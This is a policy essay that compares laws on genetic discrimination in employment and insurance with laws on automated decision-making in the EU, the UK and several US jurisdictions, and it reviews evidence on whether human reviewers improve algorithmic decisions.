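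Many plaintiffs misunderstood what the law covered. Courts decided 18 of the cases by asking whether the information was genetic, and half of those plaintiffs had assumed that anything biological would count, including race, allergies and HIV. One woman told a court that her psychosis was a symptom of Huntington's disease. The judge ruled that this defeated her GINA claim because she was complaining about an illness and not a genetic risk, although the law would have protected her from discrimination over the same gene before she became ill.

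Judges sometimes narrowed the category further. A Wells Fargo employee whose mother had AIDS lost her claim because the illness gave her no inherited risk, although the law's text covers any disease in a parent.

Twelve of the 48 cases ended well for the plaintiff, but seven of those results were procedural or left the dispute open. The clearest successes involved questions about family history. The fire department of Moraine, Ohio, dismissed a firefighter who refused an annual medical examination whose questionnaire asked about heart disease in his family. The city blamed the doctor for adding the question, but the court held the city responsible.

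Areheart and Roberts conclude that GINA has worked better as a privacy law than as a discrimination law. A handful of court victories is weak evidence, but the conclusion makes sense because the two kinds of claim need different proof. A form that asks about a parent's illnesses is itself evidence of an unlawful request, while a dismissed worker has to show the manager's motive. One temporary worker told colleagues about breast cancer in her family and then lost her job after missing work for cancer tests. She lost her appeal because the judges thought connecting her family history to the loss of her job would take "rank speculation".

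A notorious GINA case began when somebody repeatedly defecated in a Georgia warehouse belonging to Atlas Logistics. The company took cheek swabs from two workers to compare their DNA with the evidence. Neither matched, and both sued. Atlas argued that Congress meant the law to cover only medical tests. The judge disagreed, and in 2015 a jury awarded the two men $2.2 million, although federal limits on damages allow at most $300,000 each. They won because GINA covers genetic tests whatever the employer wants them for, so a law that only prohibited acting on predicted illness would not have helped them.

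### Complaints, lawsuits and public awareness

Workers must normally complain to the EEOC before suing. It received 201 complaints under GINA in 2010, 333 in both 2013 and 2014, and 206 in 2017, out of more than 84,000 of all kinds that year. Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Bias Law Has Worked Perfectly, or Maybe Not at All* (2020) counted 12 GINA lawsuits that the agency had filed, none of them after 2017. Several ended in settlements over questions about family medical history. The nursing home Founders Pavilion, for example, settled for $370,000 in 2014. In 2023 the retailer Dollar General paid $1 million to settle a 2017 EEOC suit over similar questions to job applicants.

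The law professor Matt Bodie, reviewing Areheart and Roberts's article for Jotwell, reads the small number of cases as a sign of success, reasoning that employers have learned to leave genetic information alone. But court records alone can't confirm this, because there would also be few cases if employers had never wanted genetic tests or if workers didn't know their rights.

Surveys show that many people didn't know about GINA. In one, 54% of 1,699 people had never heard of it, while 61% worried about genetic discrimination by health insurers. In a smaller one, only 26 of 295 people had heard of it and 10 understood what it covered. Of 401 family doctors, 55% knew nothing about it. These surveys date from GINA's first few years, so awareness may have risen since, but the law could not calm the fears of people who hadn't heard of it. Medical genetic testing stayed roughly flat for most of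 GINA's first decade, so the act did little to achieve its main purpose.

Some of the remaining fear is justified, because GINA doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurers. A Massachusetts legislator quoted by Agency Checklists (2026) said that some residents with a strong family history of cancer avoid testing for this reason. In February 2026 the ALS Association, which represents people with a fatal nerve disease, told NCOIL (2026), a council of state legislators that drafts model insurance laws, that people may have to choose between learning about their future health and protecting their chance of buying life insurance. Clayton and colleagues warn that a weak law can make people feel safer than they are, which reduces pressure for a stronger one.

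### Life insurance: thresholds and bans

Life insurance has a problem that health insurance mostly avoids, because customers choose how large a payout to buy. People who know they are at high risk buy more insurance, which insurers call adverse selection. In an invented example, 1,000 people each buy €200,000 of cover. Two of them carry a gene that gives them a 40% chance of dying during the policy, and the other 998 have a 1% chance. If the insurer cannot identify the carriers, it must charge everyone about €2,156 to cover its payouts, compared with €2,000 if there were no carriers. If the two carriers each buy €2 million of cover instead, the price of a €200,000 policy rises to about €3,530.

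The Netherlands deals with this by setting a financial threshold. Only for policies above it may an insurer ask for the result of a genetic test that someone took before having symptoms. With a threshold of €300,000, insurers in the example could ask the carriers who wanted €2 million for their results, but not those who bought ordinary policies. *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks* explains that the threshold also reflects solidarity, because people often need life insurance to get a mortgage and everyone shares the cost of insuring those with bad luck.

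Despite the threshold, many Dutch people at risk of inherited disease still believe that a bad test result could prevent them from getting a mortgage, even where it would not, and some avoid testing for that reason. A rule that protects people up to a certain sum may be fair but hard to explain.

In 2019, Australian life insurers agreed not to use genetic results for policies below certain caps, such as A$500,000 of death cover. According to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee, the government found that Australians were still delaying or avoiding tests, and announced a total ban in September 2024. Insurance News' *Genetic test ban awaits Senate nod* reports that the committee thought people's worries were "well-founded". Because the Australian caps, unlike the Dutch threshold, depended on a voluntary agreement, it is unclear whether people distrusted the caps or the insurers.

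The ban took effect on 8 October 2026. Cueto's *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (2026) reports penalties of up to A$1.65 million, and the Senate committee noted that companies can face larger penalties than individuals. The financial regulator enforces the ban, and customers can take disputes to an independent complaints body. Draft regulations described in the Assistant Treasurer's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) would also let the regulator issue on-the-spot notices for much smaller sums. It is too early to know whether more people will take tests, and the first official review is due after five years.

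Under the Federal Register of Legislation's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026), an insurer may not ask whether a customer or a blood relative has taken a genetic test, or whether a doctor has recommended one. It also may not use a result in assessing a customer, even if the result makes no difference to the offer. But the ban does not cover the name of a relative's diagnosed disease. An Australian whose mother has Huntington's disease can therefore be charged more for life insurance because of the 50% risk of inheriting it, though an employer in the United States is barred from using the same fact.

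The act also lets customers volunteer favorable test results, which could raise prices for people who stay silent. Suppose 100 adults each have a parent with Huntington's, and 50 of them carry the mutation. If 40 take the test and the 20 who learn they don't carry it tell their insurer, 50 of the remaining 80 are carriers, an average risk of 62.5%. The insurer may not treat one customer's silence as evidence about that customer. But if it sets its price from the claims of everyone who reports a parent with Huntington's and volunteers no test result, that price will rise over time.

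Canada's 2017 law covers more than insurance. It forbids almost anyone to require a genetic test or its results as a condition of a contract or service, with exceptions for health care and research, according to *Epigenetic Discrimination* (Dupras, Song and colleagues, 2018). During debate on an earlier version, a witness told the Senate of Canada that people take such tests for many reasons besides health, such as establishing paternity or satisfying curiosity. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of C$1 million.

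Parliament used criminal law partly because the provinces control most insurance and employment contracts. Quebec challenged the act as an intrusion on its powers, and the federal government's lawyers agreed with Quebec. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 2020, five to four. The act covers only genetic tests, so Canadian insurers, like Australian ones, can still ask about family medical history.

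### How the category leaks

Every law on genetic information has to define it, and researchers keep developing tests that are hard to classify. Epigenetic tests, for example, measure chemical marks, some of which reflect smoking, pollution or stress, while others reflect genes. In 2017 the American company GWG Life began collecting saliva from its policyholders to estimate their "biological age" from such marks. It suggested offering cheaper cover to people whose bodies seemed younger than their actual age.

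Dupras and colleagues searched the definitions in genetic discrimination policies around the world for "epigenetics", "DNA methylation" and "histone modification", and found none of these terms. Some definitions might still cover epigenetic tests by implication. GINA's probably doesn't, because it defines a genetic test as one that detects "genotypes, mutations, or chromosomal changes", and an epigenetic mark is none of these.

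Australia's new act closes this gap by covering epigenetic tests and any analysis of "biomarkers" that predicts a person's risk of disease, but it does not define "biomarkers". Cholesterol is a biomarker that predicts heart disease, so the act, read literally, seems to cover an ordinary cholesterol test. Insurers have long used cholesterol, and Murray used it as an example in 1997 to argue that genes were not special. Regulations can exclude particular tests, but the draft regulations only list 14 inherited conditions that the ban certainly covers. Researchers also speak of "vocal biomarkers", so the ban might cover a life insurer that ran the job candidate's voice model on its customers' phone calls.

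A broad definition also helps with predictions that rely partly on a genetic test, such as forecasts of when Huntington's symptoms will begin. These forecasts include genetic information, so Australian insurers are very likely barred from using them. Under laws that mention only genes, an insurer could argue that a forecast based on brain scans and blood markers alone is ordinary medical information, even if it is nearly as revealing.

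Proxy discrimination is harder to rule out by definition. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for better access to BRCA testing for African Americans. Nobody at the insurer has seen a gene test, and perhaps nobody knows about the group. But membership predicts claims because the group attracts people from families with BRCA-related cancers.

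Here is how it could work with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 customers, 50 carry a BRCA mutation and 100 belong to the group.

| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Share who make a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group members | 30 | 70 | 15.5% |
| Everyone else | 20 | 880 | 5.8% |

Carriers have a 40% chance of making a claim and non-carriers 5%, whether or not they belong to the group. If a model had data on who carries the mutation, Facebook data would not improve its predictions. Without the mutation data, the model uses group membership instead. Members make claims at nearly three times the usual rate, so the model charges all of them more, including the 70 who don't carry the mutation.

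By this test, the insurer is discriminating by proxy on the basis of genes but not race. African American customers would pay more, but membership would predict claims just as well in a model that already took race into account. A practice can therefore disadvantage one group far more than others without being proxy discrimination against that group.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that people rarely use a stand-in for a protected trait by accident, and that an obvious one such as a postcode is usually easy to spot. They think a model's use of stand-ins is "virtually inevitable" when the law bars it from using a trait that predicts the outcome and no other available data captures that trait's predictive power more directly. If the obvious proxies are removed, the model uses less obvious ones. Prince and Schwarcz reason from how these models work and don't measure how often this happens. Their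 argument also depends on how much data the model has, because a model given only people's ages could find few stand-ins for a BRCA mutation. It is still a serious reason to doubt that bans on genetic data will work for a model with thousands of inputs. GINA is especially vulnerable because it does not cover disparate impact, so a worker would have to show that the employer intended to discriminate.

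One proposed remedy would have firms use statistical methods that separate the effect of the forbidden trait from everything else. But for genes, the firm would need genetic data about at least some customers, which laws like GINA try to keep it from getting. Another remedy would reverse the usual rule and let firms use only factors that the law has approved. The Affordable Care Act does this for individual health insurance, where prices may vary only with age, location, tobacco use and family size. With a list of permitted factors, nobody has to define genetic information.

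### Counselling for some cancer risks

Singling out genes has also affected medical care. *'Why Don't We Get Counselling?'* (Davies, 2025) compares official British guidelines for BRCA mutations with those for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. People considering a BRCA test should have counselling first, preferably in two sessions, and can decide not to know. Doctors usually discover Barrett's while looking for the cause of heartburn or other symptoms. Barrett's patients get a consultation and details of support groups, but no specialist counselling before or after, and one of them asked the question in the paper's title.

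The two risks are very different. A woman with a BRCA1 mutation has a 65 to 85% chance of breast cancer by age 70, while estimates of lifetime cancer risk after a Barrett's diagnosis range from about 3% to 12.5%. Davies replies that studies find little connection between people's statistical risk and their anxiety, and that Barrett's patients also worry about their relatives. She attributes much of the difference in how the two tests are viewed to the fact that researchers intensively studied the psychological effects of genetic tests when they were new, but nobody had done the same for the older methods of examining tissue.

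This is plausible, but two guidelines and a literature review cannot prove it, and a condition with a risk closer to that of BRCA1 would make a fairer comparison. The paper also does not show that counselling would help people with Barrett's, though it reduces anxiety for people considering BRCA tests. If counselling would help, it should be offered to more patients rather than taken from those who already receive it.

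### Illinois and the right to sue

The laws described so far differ in what they protect and also in who can enforce them.

| Law | Does family history count? | Who can act on a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GINA (employment) | Yes | The EEOC, or a worker who has first complained to it |
| Canada | No | Mainly prosecutors |
| Australia | No | The regulator; customers can take disputes to a complaints body |
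| Illinois genetic law | Yes | Anyone affected, for at least $2,500 or $15,000 a violation |

Illinois passed its Genetic Information Privacy Act in 1998. Like GINA, it forbids employers to ask job applicants for genetic information, including family history. Unlike GINA, it lets applicants sue directly and collect $2,500 for a careless violation or $15,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, without proving that the question harmed them. Very few people sued under it in its first 25 years or so.

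Lawyers learned how valuable that kind of remedy was from another Illinois law. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans or voiceprints, and to destroy them within three years of last dealing with the person. People can collect $1,000 or $5,000 for a violation. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had scanned a 14-year-old's thumb for a season pass without his mother's consent. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people can sue over a violation like this without showing further injury.

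Large payments followed. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over face recognition in users' photographs. In 2022 a jury found that BNSF, the railway that had refused to hire Ronald Shell, had broken the law 45,600 times by collecting truck drivers' fingerprints. At $5,000 per violation, the damages came to $228 million, but the parties later settled for $75 million.

Lawyers then turned to the genetic law, and in 2023 they filed dozens of lawsuits, mostly alleging that employers had asked new recruits about illness in the family during medical examinations. An employer that asked 1,000 applicants could owe between $2.5 million and $15 million. Under GINA, each applicant would have to complain to the EEOC and then show how the question had harmed them, which few people would bother to do.

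These lawsuits also weaken Bodie's suggestion that GINA has few cases because employers obey it. If the allegations are true, some employers were still asking forbidden questions 14 years after GINA's employment rules took effect. GINA and the Illinois genetic law protect much the same information from employers, so the difference in the number of lawsuits comes mostly from their different remedies. The long quiet period before 2023 suggests that even a generous remedy leads to few lawsuits until lawyers notice it and a court makes it easy to use.

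Strong remedies can go too far. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks the state's biometric privacy law every time it scans the same worker's finger without the required consent. The restaurant chain estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers, a sum that had little to do with how badly anyone was hurt. In 2024, the legislature limited each person to one award. The law also led Sony to keep its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, off the Illinois market.

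Better enforcement, such as larger fines, would not help people outside the category, such as the woman with symptoms of Huntington's disease or the Australian whose insurer charges her more because of her mother's illness. The candidate with the voice score has a similar problem in Illinois. She might collect $1,000 or more under the biometric law if the employer's software, without her written consent, made a voiceprint that could identify her. But if she had signed a consent form, the law would let the employer analyse her voice, and it has no rule against rejecting her because of the 20%.

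## What has happened under laws that single out automated decisions

A law on automated decisions could help the Illinois candidate, because such laws apply whatever the prediction is about. But it is hard to define which decisions count as automated. Huq pointed out that people take part in almost every decision at some stage. Each legislature therefore has to choose how much of the work a machine must do before the special rules apply.

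### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the European rule on automated decisions to a French law of January 1978, which stopped courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess someone's behaviour. The EU extended the idea to other decisions in 1995. It later became Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018.

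Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble's examples are software that refuses an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive information need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

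A European employer whose software rejected every applicant with a dementia score of 20% or more would probably have to meet the stricter condition, because the score is information about health. Consent would be a weak basis, since a job applicant would find it hard to refuse. But if a manager reads the score and then decides, Article 22 generally doesn't apply, even if the score strongly influenced the decision.

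In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities tried to narrow this loophole with guidelines saying that human involvement must be meaningful, not just a token review. A manager who signs every rejection without looking therefore does not take the decision outside Article 22. The authorities also read the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, rather than a right that each person has to claim.

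### When the score counts as the decision

The word "solely" left a gap in cases where one company computes a score and another acts on it. A German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it described its method only in outline and argued that it had merely supplied information and the lender had made the decision.

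If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed her an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice also agreed with the regulators that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle.

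The judgment therefore brings some inferences under special rules, as well as decisions. A vendor that sells the voice score to ten employers could be breaking Article 22 even if a manager at each firm signs the rejections. But whether the vendor is covered depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not know. If nine employers glance at the score and the tenth follows it blindly, the vendor has made an automated decision about only the tenth employer's applicants, though it ran the same calculation for all ten. The judges also did not say how strongly a customer must rely on a score for the rule to apply. A lender that follows the score in 95% of cases presumably relies on it enough, but one that follows it in 70% might simply have reached the same conclusions independently.

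### Uber's drivers

Regulators made little use of Article 22 for several years. The largest penalty so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* ranks the fine as the second largest under the GDPR.

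Uber has appealed. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a person took part in the decisions. Article 22 depends on that fact, and drivers cannot see it. In an earlier case brought by British and Portuguese drivers, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff reviewed fraud cases before removing anyone. The court concluded in 2023 that, for some drivers, the staff's role had been little more than symbolic.

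The process was slow. The drivers' collective complaint dates to 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. The Dutch authority examined incidents from 2018 to 2022 and issued the fine in 2026, after Uber had stopped the practices. The drivers do not receive the money and would have to claim lost earnings separately.

Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, who objected that Uber had cut drivers off without warning and said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." Only the lack of human review is specific to machines, since a dispatcher could have cut the drivers off just as suddenly. But the drivers had a real grievance, and the special rule gave a regulator the power to act on it.

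### Whether automation is "necessary" if a person could decide

Lenders and employers often rely on the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. The meaning of "necessary" is disputed, because a person could make almost any of these decisions if the company paid for enough staff. If it means that no human could do the job, the exception covers almost nothing. Under the 2017 guidelines, companies should prefer a less intrusive method where one would work, but an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to produce a shortlist.

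In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the question as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The proposal also changed Article 22 from a right not to be subject to such decisions into a list of cases in which companies may make them.

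The clause then lost ground in the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states negotiate:

- The Council's first compromise text dropped the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of European digital rights groups.
- A text of 21 May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), brought back part of the idea. Article 22 kept its old wording about a right, and the clause moved to recital 38, one of the explanatory passages in front of the articles. Under the recital, a company may automate a decision that a human could also make, but should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.
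- In June the Council was due to agree its position, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, as AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports from the Czech technology industry.
- On 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating mandate. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes changes on personal data, AI training, cookies and security incidents, and does not mention automated decisions.

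Talks between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. It did not have one on 25 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

Mikolaj Barczentewicz, whose research centre supported most of the Commission's plan, regrets the move. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), he calls the clause the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. Recitals can guide interpretation but are not binding as articles are, and the May text also gives the EDPB the job of specifying the criteria for these decisions. He expects the regulators to read any leeway narrowly, as they have before. EDRi, which counts Article 22 among the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions, welcomed the removal of the changes.

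The clause would change less than either side suggests. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result, and the stricter rule for health data would remain. But while the narrow reading requires a lender to have consent or involve staff before it refuses anyone, the clause would let software make every refusal by default, with a human looking only at the cases of people who asked. Applicants who don't know they can ask would lose out, though some others would benefit if staff would have made more mistakes than the software, as in the earlier lending example. Neither the Commission's wording nor the rule it would replace depends on whether software or staff are more accurate.

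### Britain's reversal and the delayed AI Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles from 5 February 2026. Companies may now make significant automated decisions without qualifying for an exception, provided that they tell people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data. An employer could therefore automatically reject applicants for slow typing more easily than before, but rejecting them for a dementia score would still fall under the strict rule. It is odd that a law about the method of decision-making now depends mostly on the type of information used. The change moves British law part of the way towards the rules-by-use view.

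The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further in that direction. Its "high-risk" duties cover testing, record-keeping and human oversight, and apply to AI systems in listed areas, including recruitment and credit scoring. They apply even when a manager is heavily involved. Developers are exempt if a system only does a minor task that does not materially influence the decision, but not if it profiles people, so the voice model would be covered. Nobody yet knows how well this works, because the EU has postponed the duties for the listed areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the Council's final approval of the amending law on 29 June.

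### California and Colorado

Two American states begin to apply their own rules on 1 January 2027, and they have chosen very different triggers.

California's rules apply when a business uses technology to "substantially replace" human decision-making. Earlier drafts also covered tools that substantially helped a person decide, but the privacy agency removed that part after businesses objected that the drafts were too broad. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement now requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer doesn't meet all three requirements, the decision counts as automated.

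A business covered by the rules must tell people beforehand how the technology works and what happens if they refuse it. It must then choose whether to let them opt out and use another process or let them appeal the result to a person who can overturn it. In hiring, it doesn't have to offer either option if the tool only assesses the applicant's ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Most smaller firms are exempt, because the rules cover only businesses that have revenue above about $28 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make most of their money from selling or sharing personal information.

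Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. The legislature postponed it and then repealed it before it applied. Its replacement, SB 26-189, covers technology whose output a firm uses to "make, guide or assist" an important decision, but only where the output "materially influences" the result, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law can cover firms of any size, including non-profits.

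Colorado's law applies broadly, but its duties are fairly light. A public notice can be enough to warn people before a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the firm must describe it in plain language and explain what part the technology played. The person then has the limited rights to correction and human reconsideration described earlier. California's law applies more narrowly but gives a stronger right, since a person may be able to refuse automated decision-making altogether.

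### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has a longer record than either, because the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool to screen candidates in the city must have an independent auditor check it every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The employer must post a summary online and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, so it would miss the voice model's effect on older speakers. A bad result does not oblige the employer to stop using the tool, although the figures could help someone sue under other laws.

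In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for these postings on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment. The city's rules define this narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Each employer applies this definition to itself and does not have to disclose its conclusion. A missing posting may therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, thinks its tool falls outside the definition, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty.

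The definition leaves employers room to avoid the law even when a model largely determines the outcome. In an invented example, a firm ranks candidates by a total in which the model's score counts for 40% and the interview for 60%. The interview has more weight, so the tool falls outside the law. But if the model's scores run from 0 to 100 and the interviewers give everybody between 70 and 75, the model can move a candidate's total by 40 points and the interview by only 3. The model then decides almost every ranking, although the employer has reported the weights accurately.

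The city did little to test employers' claims. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received two complaints about such tools in about two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with these tools, three-quarters of their calls did not reach the right department.

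Complaints were always an unlikely way to enforce this law, because a candidate who received no notice does not know that a tool judged her. GINA's plaintiffs, by contrast, saw the question about family illness on the form. Penalties are also small, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation. An employer whose audit would look bad may choose to risk a fine rather than publish evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. The published audits are therefore likely to make the tools in general use look better than they are.

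### The candidate under four triggers

If the employer is large enough for every law to apply and has the candidate's voice score of 20%, whether she gets any protection depends on what happens next.

| How the employer reaches the rejection | GDPR Article 22 | California | Colorado | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone at 20% or above | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A manager signs each rejection without looking further | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
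| A manager weighs the score equally with the interview, and it tips the balance | Probably not | No | Yes | No |
| A manager weighs the score but would have rejected her anyway | Probably not | No | Probably not | No |
| A manager or a neurologist estimates 20% without software | No | No | No | No |

Using the table requires finding out which row applies. That can be difficult, because a manager who signs without looking will usually say that he looked, and the candidate was not in the room. California's test is at least specific enough for a lawyer to ask useful questions, such as whether the manager knew that four in five people with this score stay well, whether he read anything else, and whether he had ever overruled the model.

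Colorado's trigger has a different problem, because nobody knows in advance whether a score will affect the outcome. The firm must give notice before it uses the technology, so a cautious firm will notify everyone. After rejecting an applicant, however, the firm could argue that her references were poor and the score made no difference. That claim would be as hard to check as the judge's similar statement in *Loomis*.

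California's hiring exception may also matter more than its trigger. A model that predicts illness decades ahead does not assess whether a candidate can do the job now, so the employer would have to offer her an opt-out or an appeal. If the vendor sells the same model as a test of communication skills, the employer will say that the model measures only ability, and she would have to show that it doesn't work for that purpose or that it discriminates.

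Even where all four laws apply, none requires the employer to disregard a risk of future illness. Suppose the candidate opts out in California and the firm sends her to the neurologist instead. If the neurologist also puts the risk at 20%, California's rules give her no further protection, and she may still lose the job. Her best protection would then be the federal limit on medical examinations.

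### When human review helps

Most of these laws treat human involvement as the remedy for an automated decision. Whether that improves decisions depends on how well people can tell the machine's mistakes from its correct results. In an invented example, a model rejects 100 applicants, 90 rightly and 10 wrongly, and a reviewer checks them all. She reverses half of the wrong rejections but also 10% of the right ones. She corrects 5 mistakes and makes 9 new ones, so 14 decisions are wrong instead of 10. With these proportions, review helps only if she is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong rejection as a right one. Improving on the model gets harder as the model becomes more accurate.

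Review on request gives different results, because people who know that a decision is wrong are more likely to ask for a review. If 20 of the 100 ask for one and 8 of them have a good case, the same reviewer corrects 4 mistakes and introduces about 1. This favours review on request over review of everything, at least for decisions that people can recognise as wrong. Review on request works badly for a dementia score, because the candidate has no way to know whether she will fall ill.

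Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). People working with AI usually did better than people alone. But on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved a decision. Adding people tended to lower accuracy when the AI was more accurate than they were, while the combination tended to beat both when the people were more accurate. Most of the experiments predate today's models, which are better at many of these tasks, so the AI is probably now the more accurate of the two more often.

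Human reviewers often accept an automated system's mistakes, even when they are specialists with the evidence in front of them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings presented as AI output, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong.

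Hiring managers have less information to work with. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose applicants for various jobs, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white applicants about equally often. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its recommendations in up to about 90% of cases. A manager who reads the voice score before listening to the interview may well hear the hesitation the score led him to expect.

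The evidence from courts is mixed. The earlier bail study found that nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers decided at random whether the court would see an algorithm's recommendation. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that seeing it did not noticeably improve decisions about cash bail. They also found that the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the court, mainly because it recommended harsh conditions for too many people who would have caused no trouble. The Wisconsin tool was a simple points system, and a better model might have reversed the result. Neither study supports a general presumption for or against human review.

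People do catch errors when they have information that the machine lacks. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault had made the software display wrong risk scores for some families. Nobody had told the staff about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had heard the call and could read the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

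When reviewers see the advice also matters. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that participants relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it, or ask for it. Participants liked these arrangements least, and companies may dislike them too, because automation saves little time if a reviewer has to form her own opinion of every case.

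California's test requires a reviewer who understands the output, analyses it and can change the result. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment would have met these sensible requirements. But the test doesn't require the reviewer to have any information the model lacks, or to be good at spotting mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green fears that a nominal human check makes it easier to justify a bad system. He proposes that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the people assigned to oversee it can do so.

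A regulator could start checking whether reviewers really review automated decisions by measuring how often they reverse them. A manager who has approved 5,000 rejections in a row is probably approving them without review, but a manager could pass that test by reversing 2% at random. It would be more informative to insert cases with known faults, such as a score computed from another applicant's recording, and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports already do this with security staff by projecting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags.
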